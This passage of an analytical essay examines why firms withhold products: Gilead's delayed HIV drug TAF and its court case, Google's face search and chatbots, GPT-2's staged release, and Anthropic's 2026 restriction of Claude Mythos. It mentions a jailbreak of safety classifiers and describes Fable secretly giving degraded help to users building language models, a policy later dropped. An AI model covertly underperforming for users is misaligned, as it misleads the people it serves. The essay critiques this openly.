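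The two sides agreed that TAF would displace TDF's sales but disagreed about whether Gilead knew in 2004 that TAF was better. A two-week trial on so few people is weak evidence about long-term damage. The launch date fits the patients' account, since the replacement effect shrinks when an old drug is about to lose its patent, but it also fits Gilead's account about ageing patients. Cost alone does not convincingly explain the delay, since Gilead estimated that finishing TAF's development would cost about $100 million, and its tenofovir drugs brought in $101.8 billion between 2001 and 2021.

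Even if the patients were right about Gilead's motive, TAF was not a working product in 2004. They conceded that Gilead did not yet have enough data to get it approved. Like the drug projects that companies drop after mergers, TAF is a case of halted development rather than a finished product kept off the market.

### What the courts decided

The patients relied on a California law of 1872 that makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through carelessness. They did not claim that TDF was defective, and they accepted that some people still prefer it. In January 2024 a state appeals court agreed that a company that has invented a drug it knows to be safer and equally effective must take reasonable care in deciding when to sell it. The court dismissed a separate claim that Gilead had fraudulently concealed information.

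To decide the legal question, the appeals court assumed that the allegations about Gilead's knowledge and motive were true, but it made no finding on whether they were.

On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–1 and ordered judgment for Gilead. Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules* describes the ruling as ending years of litigation.

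The majority reasoned that a company cannot know from early trials that a new drug is safer. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval, and even after approval a doctor may prefer the old drug for a particular patient. The majority therefore considered the link between a pause in development and a patient's injury too uncertain. It doubted that a manufacturer could ever be liable for carelessness if its product wasn't defective, but did not decide that question. Chief Justice Guerrero, who agreed only with the result, would have ruled out such claims.

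The Supreme Court made no finding about why Gilead stopped work on TAF, and no jury will now decide.

It is unclear how the ruling would apply to a company that shelved a fully tested drug. The court said drug makers owe users of a non-defective drug no duty of care in deciding "whether and when" to sell a safer one. These words seem to cover a fully tested drug, and Justice Evans, who dissented, feared they did. But the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* that the court's reasoning depends heavily on the fact that TAF had not completed large trials or gained approval.

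### Would a duty of care bring safer drugs sooner?

Evans argued that companies with a patent monopoly need the threat of lawsuits because they have no competitor to hurry them. Patients who needed tenofovir could get it only from Gilead. If a company had to pay for injuries it could reasonably have prevented, it would have to weigh them against its profits. It could still defend a delay by showing, for example, that it had put the money into a more urgent disease.

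The majority thought a duty might make companies do less research on alternatives. Drug makers commonly test a backup in case their first choice fails. If a promising early result could later become evidence against them, they might not test the backup, or might delay the first drug until they had tested every alternative. They might also spend money on small improvements to existing drugs instead of on diseases that have no treatment.

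The tobacco industry offers some evidence that fear of lawsuits can keep a safer product off the market. In 1966 a lawyer for American Tobacco told the company's scientists that if they repeated Wynder's mouse experiments, opponents would call it an "admission" that such work had meaning. RJR closed its own animal laboratory in 1970. One of its scientists said the company did not want to collect information that might count against it. Officials said an outside council could do the tests more efficiently.

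Drug companies are in a different position, because they can't sell a drug without testing it and they need backups when so many drugs fail. They are unlikely to abandon backups altogether, and a more realistic danger is that they would avoid direct comparisons. Gilead tested TAF alongside TDF, and the patients used that comparison to argue that Gilead knew which was safer. A cautious company could test the new drug by itself, leaving doctors with less information about which to prescribe.

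Neither side could show how large these effects would be. Evans cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which thought liability was unlikely to decide whether companies develop many drugs for rare conditions. RAND also said it could not weigh the overall benefits of drug litigation against the costs. In 2017 the California court had rejected a similar warning about innovation in a case about drug labels. The majority replied that correcting a label costs far less than years of clinical trials.

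A narrower duty could apply only to approved drugs. By then the company would know much more about the drug's safety and would have paid for most of the research. But it could avoid the duty by stopping development before the final trials, as Gilead did in 2004.

Enforcing any duty would also depend on patients learning that a safer drug existed. Gilead's patients could argue that TAF came too late partly because it eventually came out. If the company had abandoned it for good, far fewer would have known there was anything to sue over.

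## When has fear of harm or disgrace kept a product back?

Fear of harm or disgrace helped delay Google's chatbots and OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and it probably helped keep Google from releasing a tool that identifies strangers by their faces. Others eventually offered something similar in all three cases. Google released a chatbot after ChatGPT threatened its search business, but it did not release face search even after start-ups did.

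### Putting names to strangers' faces

Google's Goggles app could translate text or identify a building from a phone picture. Google also developed software that would have let the app recognise people, but scrapped it before launch. "We built that technology, and we withheld it," Eric Schmidt, the company's executive chairman, told a conference in May 2011, according to a news report reposted by Free Article Hub (2011).

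Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that Google's system had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone from a front-on photograph if at least 13 pictures of that person were online, the Star Tribune reported. Even at that rate, the tool would have been useful to a stalker as well as to someone who had forgotten a name at a party.

Schmidt's stated reason was that people could use face recognition "in a very bad way as well as a very good way", as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* One example was a dictator using it, the journalist Kashmir Hill told Allyn in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*. But the Goggles version would have recognised only people who had put their photographs in a database for that purpose. If Google had worried only about exposing people against their will, it could have launched that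 version with a check that people were adding only photographs of themselves.

Google had commercial reasons for caution too. Schmidt thought that if face recognition became popular, governments might pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to *Schmidt* (2011) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such laws could have restricted Google's other uses of personal data. The company was also recovering from the 2010 launch of Buzz, a social network that had made public whom its users emailed most. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that Schmidt offered the delay as a sign that Google had listened to its critics. Holding back face recognition could therefore help repair the company's reputation.

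Facebook's engineers built a similar tool and tested it internally. In 2021 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that a device able to identify someone at a dinner party would be "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP. Facebook also had a legal reason to wait, since Illinois and some other states restrict how companies use face scans.

Clearview AI, a start-up, was less cautious. By January 2020 it had copied more than 3 billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, and some 600 law-enforcement agencies were using its app, according to *Facial Recognition and the Danger of Automated Authoritarianism* (Bailey, 2020). Hill later told the digital rights group EFF that the collection had reached 30 billion. Clearview sold its service to the police, while PimEyes, a website developed by two hackers in Poland, let the public search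 for a face. Neither had an older product that a scandal or a new privacy law could damage. Google and Facebook's restraint didn't keep face search from the police or stalkers, though it probably kept it off most people's phones.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition. IBM stopped offering general-purpose software for it, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon, whose employees had objected to the police sales in 2018, barred police from using its Rekognition service for a year. It said it wanted to give Congress time to act, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. Clearview, another face recognition company, kept selling to the police. Police contracts were probably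 a small part of the business of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, so they could avoid a good deal of criticism while losing little revenue.

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since returned to the idea. The Information's *Meta Renews Work on Facial Recognition Tech as Privacy Worries Fade* links the change to less aggressive regulators in Washington. In June 2026 WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's smart glasses, which was on 50 million phones. The feature appeared designed to identify people seen through the glasses. According to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, Meta had added parts of it as early as January but had apparently not switched it on, and said it was only exploring the technology. Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reports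 that Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's discovery. The removal shows that Meta still fears bad publicity, though it may not have given up on the feature.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

By 2020, two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had built a chatbot called Meena that could debate philosophy and make puns about cows and horses. They pushed the company to release it, but managers stalled, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google continued the work under the name LaMDA.

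Google's leaders worried that the chatbot did not meet the company's policies on AI safety and fairness, Android Police reports. Such chatbots can state falsehoods confidently or produce insults, and Microsoft had already withdrawn one, Tay, after it became highly offensive. Google was also in public disputes with its staff. It parted with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 and dismissed the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022, after he said that LaMDA was sentient.

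Google also had a commercial reason for caution, because people who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to click on the advertisements beside search results, which bring in more than half of its revenue. Shazeer predicted in a memo that Meena could replace the search engine and generate trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. The replacement effect would have made Google less eager to launch than a start-up. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, since the executives' reasons were safety and fairness, according to press accounts.

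It's also unclear when the chatbot became good enough to sell. Millions of people used ChatGPT even though it also made things up, so LaMDA would probably have found users in 2022. Meena, in 2020, was weaker, and nobody had yet shown that the public would tolerate its mistakes. In August 2022 Google began a cautious release of a limited version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to a news report reposted by Kowatek.

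By then many of the people who could build such systems had left Google. De Freitas and Shazeer quit in 2021 and founded Character.AI to make chatbots. Other former Google researchers started Cohere, Adept and Inflection AI. Google was keeping back its product but had published much of the research needed to make one, including a 2017 paper by Shazeer and seven colleagues on the design that most later language models use.

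OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, within weeks Google's executives had declared a "Code Red" to focus on AI, and the company later lowered its standards for launching its own chatbot, Bard, which made some employees uneasy. Google also made it harder for researchers to publish. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google had learned that a competitor could attract its users, but little about whether chatbots were safe.

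Google's fear of embarrassment was reasonable. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Two months later an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

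Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI (Bloomberg Law, *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded*, 2025).

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines about unicorns in the Andes, it could continue them as a plausible news story that quoted an expert. OpenAI had four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. It published only the smallest at first and released the others over nine months.

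| Released in 2019 | Parameters | What others published before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No model with similar text generation |
| May | 355 million | Smaller versions of Grover, a model for writing fake news |
| August | 774 million | Models of about 1.5 billion parameters from Brown University students and Salesforce |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.)

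OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected others to reproduce the model, but hoped to give researchers time to discuss the risks first.

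OpenAI's staff also wanted to set an example. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, by Shevlane, quotes a senior employee who recalled withholding the model partly for fear of misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". AI researchers normally published their models, and the staff thought this had to change before models became more dangerous. They had also read a Google blog post about generating long articles, and wanted to shape the discussion before Google did.

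GPT-2 fits the definition of withholding less well than the other cases because OpenAI would have given the model away, not sold it. But the model clearly had commercial value. By July 2019 another developer had used a released version to build a tool that suggested code as programmers typed.

### What the nine months achieved

OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people discussed misuse, but that OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals would have been much harder to spot. The monitoring is also weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had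 published the largest model in February.

Outside researchers tested what people could do with GPT-2. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of it further on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more willing to release the largest model.

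By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, also tried, and announced in June that he would publish his copy unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's policy chief explained the possible misuses to him but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then told him that GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous, but that AI developers needed to get used to taking their time before a release. Leahy did not want to be the first to break that norm, so he did not release his model, which turned out to be much worse than the original.

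In August two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and say the students had no experience with language modelling. They argued that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

Google gave Leahy and the Brown students their computing power for free. Shevlane explains that Google wanted researchers to use its chips instead of Nvidia's, and that a popular project like GPT-2 was good advertising. According to one of the Brown students, Google's team was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly. The team seems to have worried more about press coverage than about what people might do with the model.

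Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. Because of it, a malicious user would have had to wait about four to seven months longer to download something similar to the full model. The delay mattered mainly for people without much money or skill. In February, Howard (2019) had estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that anyone with about $100,000 could build the model, and thought the most likely serious threat was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. OpenAI's decision would hardly have stopped such a government.

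OpenAI said it released the last version in November to complete its test of a staged release. The senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many researchers thought OpenAI had kept GPT-2 back to attract attention. VentureBeat reports that critics of the decision included François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using claims of danger as clickbait, according to a blog post copied by Zeus News. EFF objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up was itself risky. People who worked on AI policy were largely positive about the decision, according to a review of the year by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

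The decision brought OpenAI publicity, which is useful to a company looking for money. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. But it shared the larger models with outside researchers before releasing them, which would be odd if the danger was only a marketing story. Its staff were also openly trying to start a debate about publishing, so they needed attention even if their concern was sincere.

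Shevlane points out that any cautious developer who calls a model dangerous because it can do something new is also claiming to have achieved something new. Researchers who compete for credit will naturally take this as a boast, and GPT-2's methods were not very original.

### Reputation, staff and rivals

An established company has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does, even if their products are equally risky. Suppose a chatbot would earn $50 million a year but has a 10 percent chance of causing a scandal. A company that already earns $100 billion a year might lose 1 percent of that, or $1 billion, in the scandal. Its expected loss is $100 million, so it should hold the chatbot back. A start-up with nothing else to sell can lose only the chatbot's earnings, so it still expects to make $45 million and should launch.

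Now suppose the start-up's chatbot will take $2 billion a year from the large company unless the company launches one too. Then the risk of a scandal is no longer a good reason to wait. This is roughly what happened to Google in 2022. Clearview and PimEyes did not take Google's customers in the same way, which may be why Google left face search to them. Allyn reports that most people who follow the industry expect the big companies to release it eventually. Smart glasses could push the companies to do so, because a company whose glasses can't identify people might lose buyers to one whose glasses can.

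A firm that releases a product only after a rival launches a similar one may still have been sincerely worried about harm, because holding back prevents less harm once the public can get one elsewhere. But a rival's launch also makes the product less shocking, so a firm that fears only disgrace will become more willing to release it, even if it is as dangerous as ever.

Employees can push a company to release a technology or to hold it back. Some Amazon employees wanted the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, while Google's chatbot researchers wanted to launch. Employees who want a launch can often get one by leaving, since investors will pay for what they know. Those who object can refuse to do the work or embarrass the company, but if they leave, the project loses some of its critics. Staff objections are therefore likely to slow a company only while it needs those employees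 or cares what outsiders think.

Professional norms mostly discouraged withholding. Unlike AT&T's managers, who had wanted to control everything attached to their network, AI researchers believed in publishing. Leahy described the rule as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". Face recognition researchers released their work for a different reason. Each assumed that somebody else would deal with the social consequences, according to a talk published by the University of Virginia School of Law.

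OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 shifted publishing norms a little. The Grover team, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs each held back some of their own models in 2019. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published only the code. A senior OpenAI employee attributed this to a wish to avoid bad press. The Brown students, who had much less to fear from bad press, published everything.

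Voluntary caution also becomes harder to maintain as copying gets cheaper. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). A leak can undo a staged release much faster. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the model itself, but someone leaked the model after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

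OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access instead of publishing the model for download. This let it cut off customers who misused the model. Its caution now also protected its income, and the same is true of later models that developers offer only to selected customers, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

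## Why did AI developers restrict their strongest models in 2026?

Anthropic restricted its strongest model in 2026 mainly because the model was very good at breaking into computer systems and the company did not yet have reliable safeguards against that use. Limited computing power probably affected the price and the pace of the release. Anthropic also wanted to avoid helping its rivals, but that better explains the limits on the later public version than the original decision. OpenAI and Google also restricted strong models, though their reasons are less clear.

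### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix security flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. By early June, the group had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

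Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens they put into the model and $125 for every million it produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

Anthropic restricted its model mainly because it had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Attackers could use the same ability. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to find flaws before attackers did.

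Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of Mythos Preview, compares it with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a similar test. In an outside evaluation, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated network had no active defences, and the model failed in another simulation, of an industrial control system.

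Mythos Preview is a clear case of withholding. It worked, companies were willing to use it, and no law stopped Anthropic from selling it. According to the system card, the company's safety policy did not require the restriction either, so the decision was voluntary. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether.

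### One model under two names

Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted everyone to have models as capable as Mythos Preview, once it could detect and block their most dangerous answers. On June 9, it launched a successor in two versions, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains are the same underlying model. Everyone could use Fable 5, but only Project Glasswing partners could initially use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

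Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request sent to Fable. If a request seems to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens if the request looks like part of an attempt at distillation, or training another model on Fable's answers. A programmer could use Fable to rewrite a payroll system, but a question about breaking into one would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

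Fable 5 gave the public almost no new cybersecurity capability. Anthropic reports that it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers catch them. Without those classifiers, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | Public version | Price per million tokens (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
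| April 7 | Mythos Preview | None | $25, $125 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | $10, $50 |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | $10, $50 (Fable) |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | $8, $40 |

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for its September models, limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as security and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, which also reduced the blocks on its cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on security or biomedical research to apply for the November version of Mythos. By then Anthropic's restrictions applied more to certain uses of its models than to any one model.

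### Nineteen days offline

Three days after the June launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order barred Anthropic from giving access to foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in how the United States uses export controls on AI, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

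The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak exposed nothing special, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

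Those 19 days don't count as withholding, since Anthropic was obeying a government order that it could not apply to foreigners alone. The order also makes it harder to say who was holding back Mythos 5 afterwards. The restriction in April was Anthropic's own decision, but by the end of June the decision was partly the government's. The government approved the model's return to a set of American organisations on June 26, and Anthropic kept coordinating with officials about giving it to others.

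### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By November it had a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes in a comparison of security skills. That two competitors set similar limits is some evidence that the danger of misuse was real, because OpenAI had little reason to join a rival's publicity campaign. The evidence is not strong, since the companies may have copied each other or responded to the same officials.

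Google's case is harder to interpret. In October it released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, while the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first for general ability (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Companies often try a new product on a few customers before a full launch, to find faults or estimate how much capacity they will need. The restriction would count as withholding only if Google thought the model was ready to sell and still kept it from other customers, and the short limited release alone isn't enough to tell.

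### Six possible reasons

Anthropic said its reasons were the risk of misuse and the lack of adequate safeguards. Other motives are also plausible, and they would lead to different release dates, prices, customers and safeguards.

| Main reason | Access widens when | Price | First users | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | Defenders have repaired the flaws | No clear effect | People who defend computer systems | Vetting and monitoring |
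| Missing safeguards | The safeguards pass their tests | No clear effect | People who can be trusted without them | Blocks on dangerous topics |
| Scarce computing power | Capacity grows or running costs fall | High, then falling | Whoever will pay most | Limits on the amount of use |
| Fear of distillation | Rivals have similar models | No clear effect | Firms that don't train models | Blocks on copying |
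| Publicity | The announcement has had its effect | No clear effect | Famous companies | As few as possible |
| Value of internal use | The developer has something better for itself | High | Nobody outside the company | Blocks on AI research |

### Misuse and safeguards

The choice of partners is consistent with a fear of misuse. The partners maintained software that many other people rely on, and their terms of access limited them to security work. Anthropic monitored their use of Mythos Preview but did not block requests, because a defender may need to build an attack to learn whether a flaw is serious.

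Anthropic was also fairly specific about the danger. In April it judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons would have stayed low even if everyone had the model. It could have made more of that risk if it had simply wanted the model to sound frightening. By June it was less sure, and Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

The timing of Fable's launch fits the view that developers restricted models because safeguards were missing better than the view that they planned to wait for repairs. Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days on what the partners had fixed, but it launched Fable after 63 days. It could do this because the classifiers were meant to stop Fable from helping with attacks whether or not the flaws had been repaired. Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for jailbreaks, and in over 1,000 hours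 of testing nobody found one that worked across a range of harmful requests, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic did not launch a filtered version in April, although it already had classifiers that could recognise requests about hacking and was using them to monitor its partners. It could have sent all such requests to an older model. One reason it didn't is that disguised requests are much harder to recognise than honest ones. Anthropic also planned to test the new safeguards on an Opus model first, where a failure would do less damage.

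Yet Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the problem only in the month before Fable's launch, by moving them from other teams. If it had moved them in April, the public might have had Fable sooner. The safeguards were a real obstacle, but how long they delayed the release depended partly on how much effort Anthropic put into the problem.

Anthropic's stated reason is more believable because the company named its condition for release in April and released a public model once it judged that it had met that condition. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to go to Opus 4.8 over time. Anthropic has since changed the biology safeguards to let more harmless questions through.

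### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Anthropic was probably short of computing power in June. It expected very high demand for Fable 5 and included the model in its subscriptions at no extra cost only until June 22. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra to use it until the company had enough capacity. When Fable returned in July, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week.

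Prices also suggest that the first model was very expensive to run and later ones were cheaper. Based on the figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 cost twice as much. By November the price of a million output tokens had fallen 68 percent, from $125 to $40. Competition could also have pushed prices down, and Anthropic hasn't published what the models cost to run.

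But a shortage of computing power can't explain who got access. If capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay $125 per million output tokens, whatever their business, and raised the price if demand was too high. It also wouldn't have offered $100 million worth of free use, enough for 800 billion output tokens at that price.

The June launch is the best test of whether Anthropic restricted its strongest model to save computing power. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 only to selected partners, but the two were the same model and differed only in their safeguards. They also had the same price, so a million tokens of either should have taken about the same computing power. Sending flagged requests to the smaller Opus 4.8 would have saved some capacity, but it can't have been much, because more than 95 percent of sessions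 were unaffected.

### Copying by rivals

Competitors can copy part of the ability of a model that was expensive to train by distillation, which means training their own models on its output. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that this is a serious threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, because cheap models, mostly Chinese, can become good enough to replace theirs. The price of output does little to prevent copying, since a rival that needed a hypothetical billion tokens from Fable would pay only $50,000.

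Anthropic worried that others would copy its models through distillation. It says it had already identified large-scale attempts to do so, and it gave Fable a classifier to detect them. Its stated concern was that the copies might lack proper safeguards, but copying would also hurt its sales.

Still, distillation is a poor explanation for the restriction in April. The first partners included Google, which competes directly with Anthropic, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which could all make good use of a rival's model. A company that mainly feared copying would hardly have started with them, even though their terms allowed only security work and a well-known partner would risk a lawsuit by cheating. Fear of copying should also have led Anthropic to protect the abilities that most customers pay for, such as writing software and analysing documents. With Fable, Anthropic instead offered those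 abilities to the public in June and held back the ones in security and biology.

Anthropic went further and launched Fable with a safeguard against rivals. When users asked for help building an advanced language model, Fable was supposed to become less useful without telling them. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of its traffic. It said it did not want to speed up other developers who might take fewer precautions. It later dropped the secrecy, and Fable now openly passes such requests to Opus 4.8. Stratechery took the original policy as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build such models.

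This safeguard doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its lead, since either motive would have led it to do the same thing. Hiding the safeguard is easier to judge, because customers can't check whether a restriction is reasonable if they don't know about it. A programmer could also have wasted days on bad advice the model had been made to give.

### Publicity and convenient safety

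Stratechery sympathises with people who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly and two months later began selling a very similar one to the public. The warning became part of how the press described the product. A picture caption in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) said that Anthropic had at first considered the model "too dangerous to release".

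The danger was real, though. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux fixed flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Stratechery itself was very impressed by Fable and accepts that a cautious release was justified. Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of public sales, then irritated biologists and security researchers by sending their harmless questions to a weaker model. It could have had most of the publicity without doing either. The government had also spent two months hearing how dangerous such a model could be, which probably made it quicker to act when someone found a jailbreak, and Anthropic lost another 19 days of sales as a result of that action.

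Publicity was still a benefit, as it had been with GPT-2, and the company must have known it would be.

Stratechery argues that Anthropic's staff believe what they say about safety, and that the safety measures keep turning out to be good for business. Apart from the limits on rivals, its main example is customer data. With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, even where it had previously promised to keep nothing. Anthropic said it needed this data to detect attacks spread over many requests and would not train models on it. Stratechery suspected that it eventually would, because real examples of customers' work are extremely valuable for training.

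So far this has not happened. By November Anthropic was preparing a system that would run its safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic would not have to keep a copy. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic would have had little reason to build this if safety had been an excuse to collect data, unless it was losing customers over the policy. It may have been, since banks and hospitals are careful about who holds their records.

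### A model for the company's own staff

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a check it had not run on earlier models. These six weeks look more like testing than withholding, because the company was still training later versions and finding out what the model could do.

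Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would have been without any AI. The company thought its research as a whole had sped up by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It expected that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had seen.

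If the pace of progress equals productivity raised to some power e, and doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, then 40^e = 2 and e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. A 30 percent speed-up would help a company in a race a great deal, but this rough estimate rests on a staff survey and on Anthropic's own judgment of how much computing power limits its research.

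A developer can still use a model it sells, so the model's usefulness to the developer is not by itself a reason to keep it off the market. It becomes a reason if serving customers would take computing power away from the developer's research, or if competitors would use the model to speed up theirs. The safeguard against building language models shows that Anthropic took the second possibility seriously.

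The value of using the models internally had probably grown by the autumn. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic had also noticed its models improving faster in April, but it credited human researchers. Both explanations could be right because they cover different periods.

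Anthropic launched new versions of Fable in September and November and cut the price, even as the internal value of its models rose. If that value were a strong reason to withhold models, Anthropic should have become slower to release them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report linking the November launch to METR's assessment, published four days earlier.

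This is good evidence about the models Anthropic has announced, but there may be others that never leave the company and so have no launch date or price list for outsiders to study. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Keeping a research method secret may now protect a company's lead better than keeping a model off the market, because customers can use a model without learning how to make a better one.

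### How Mythos differs from the older cases

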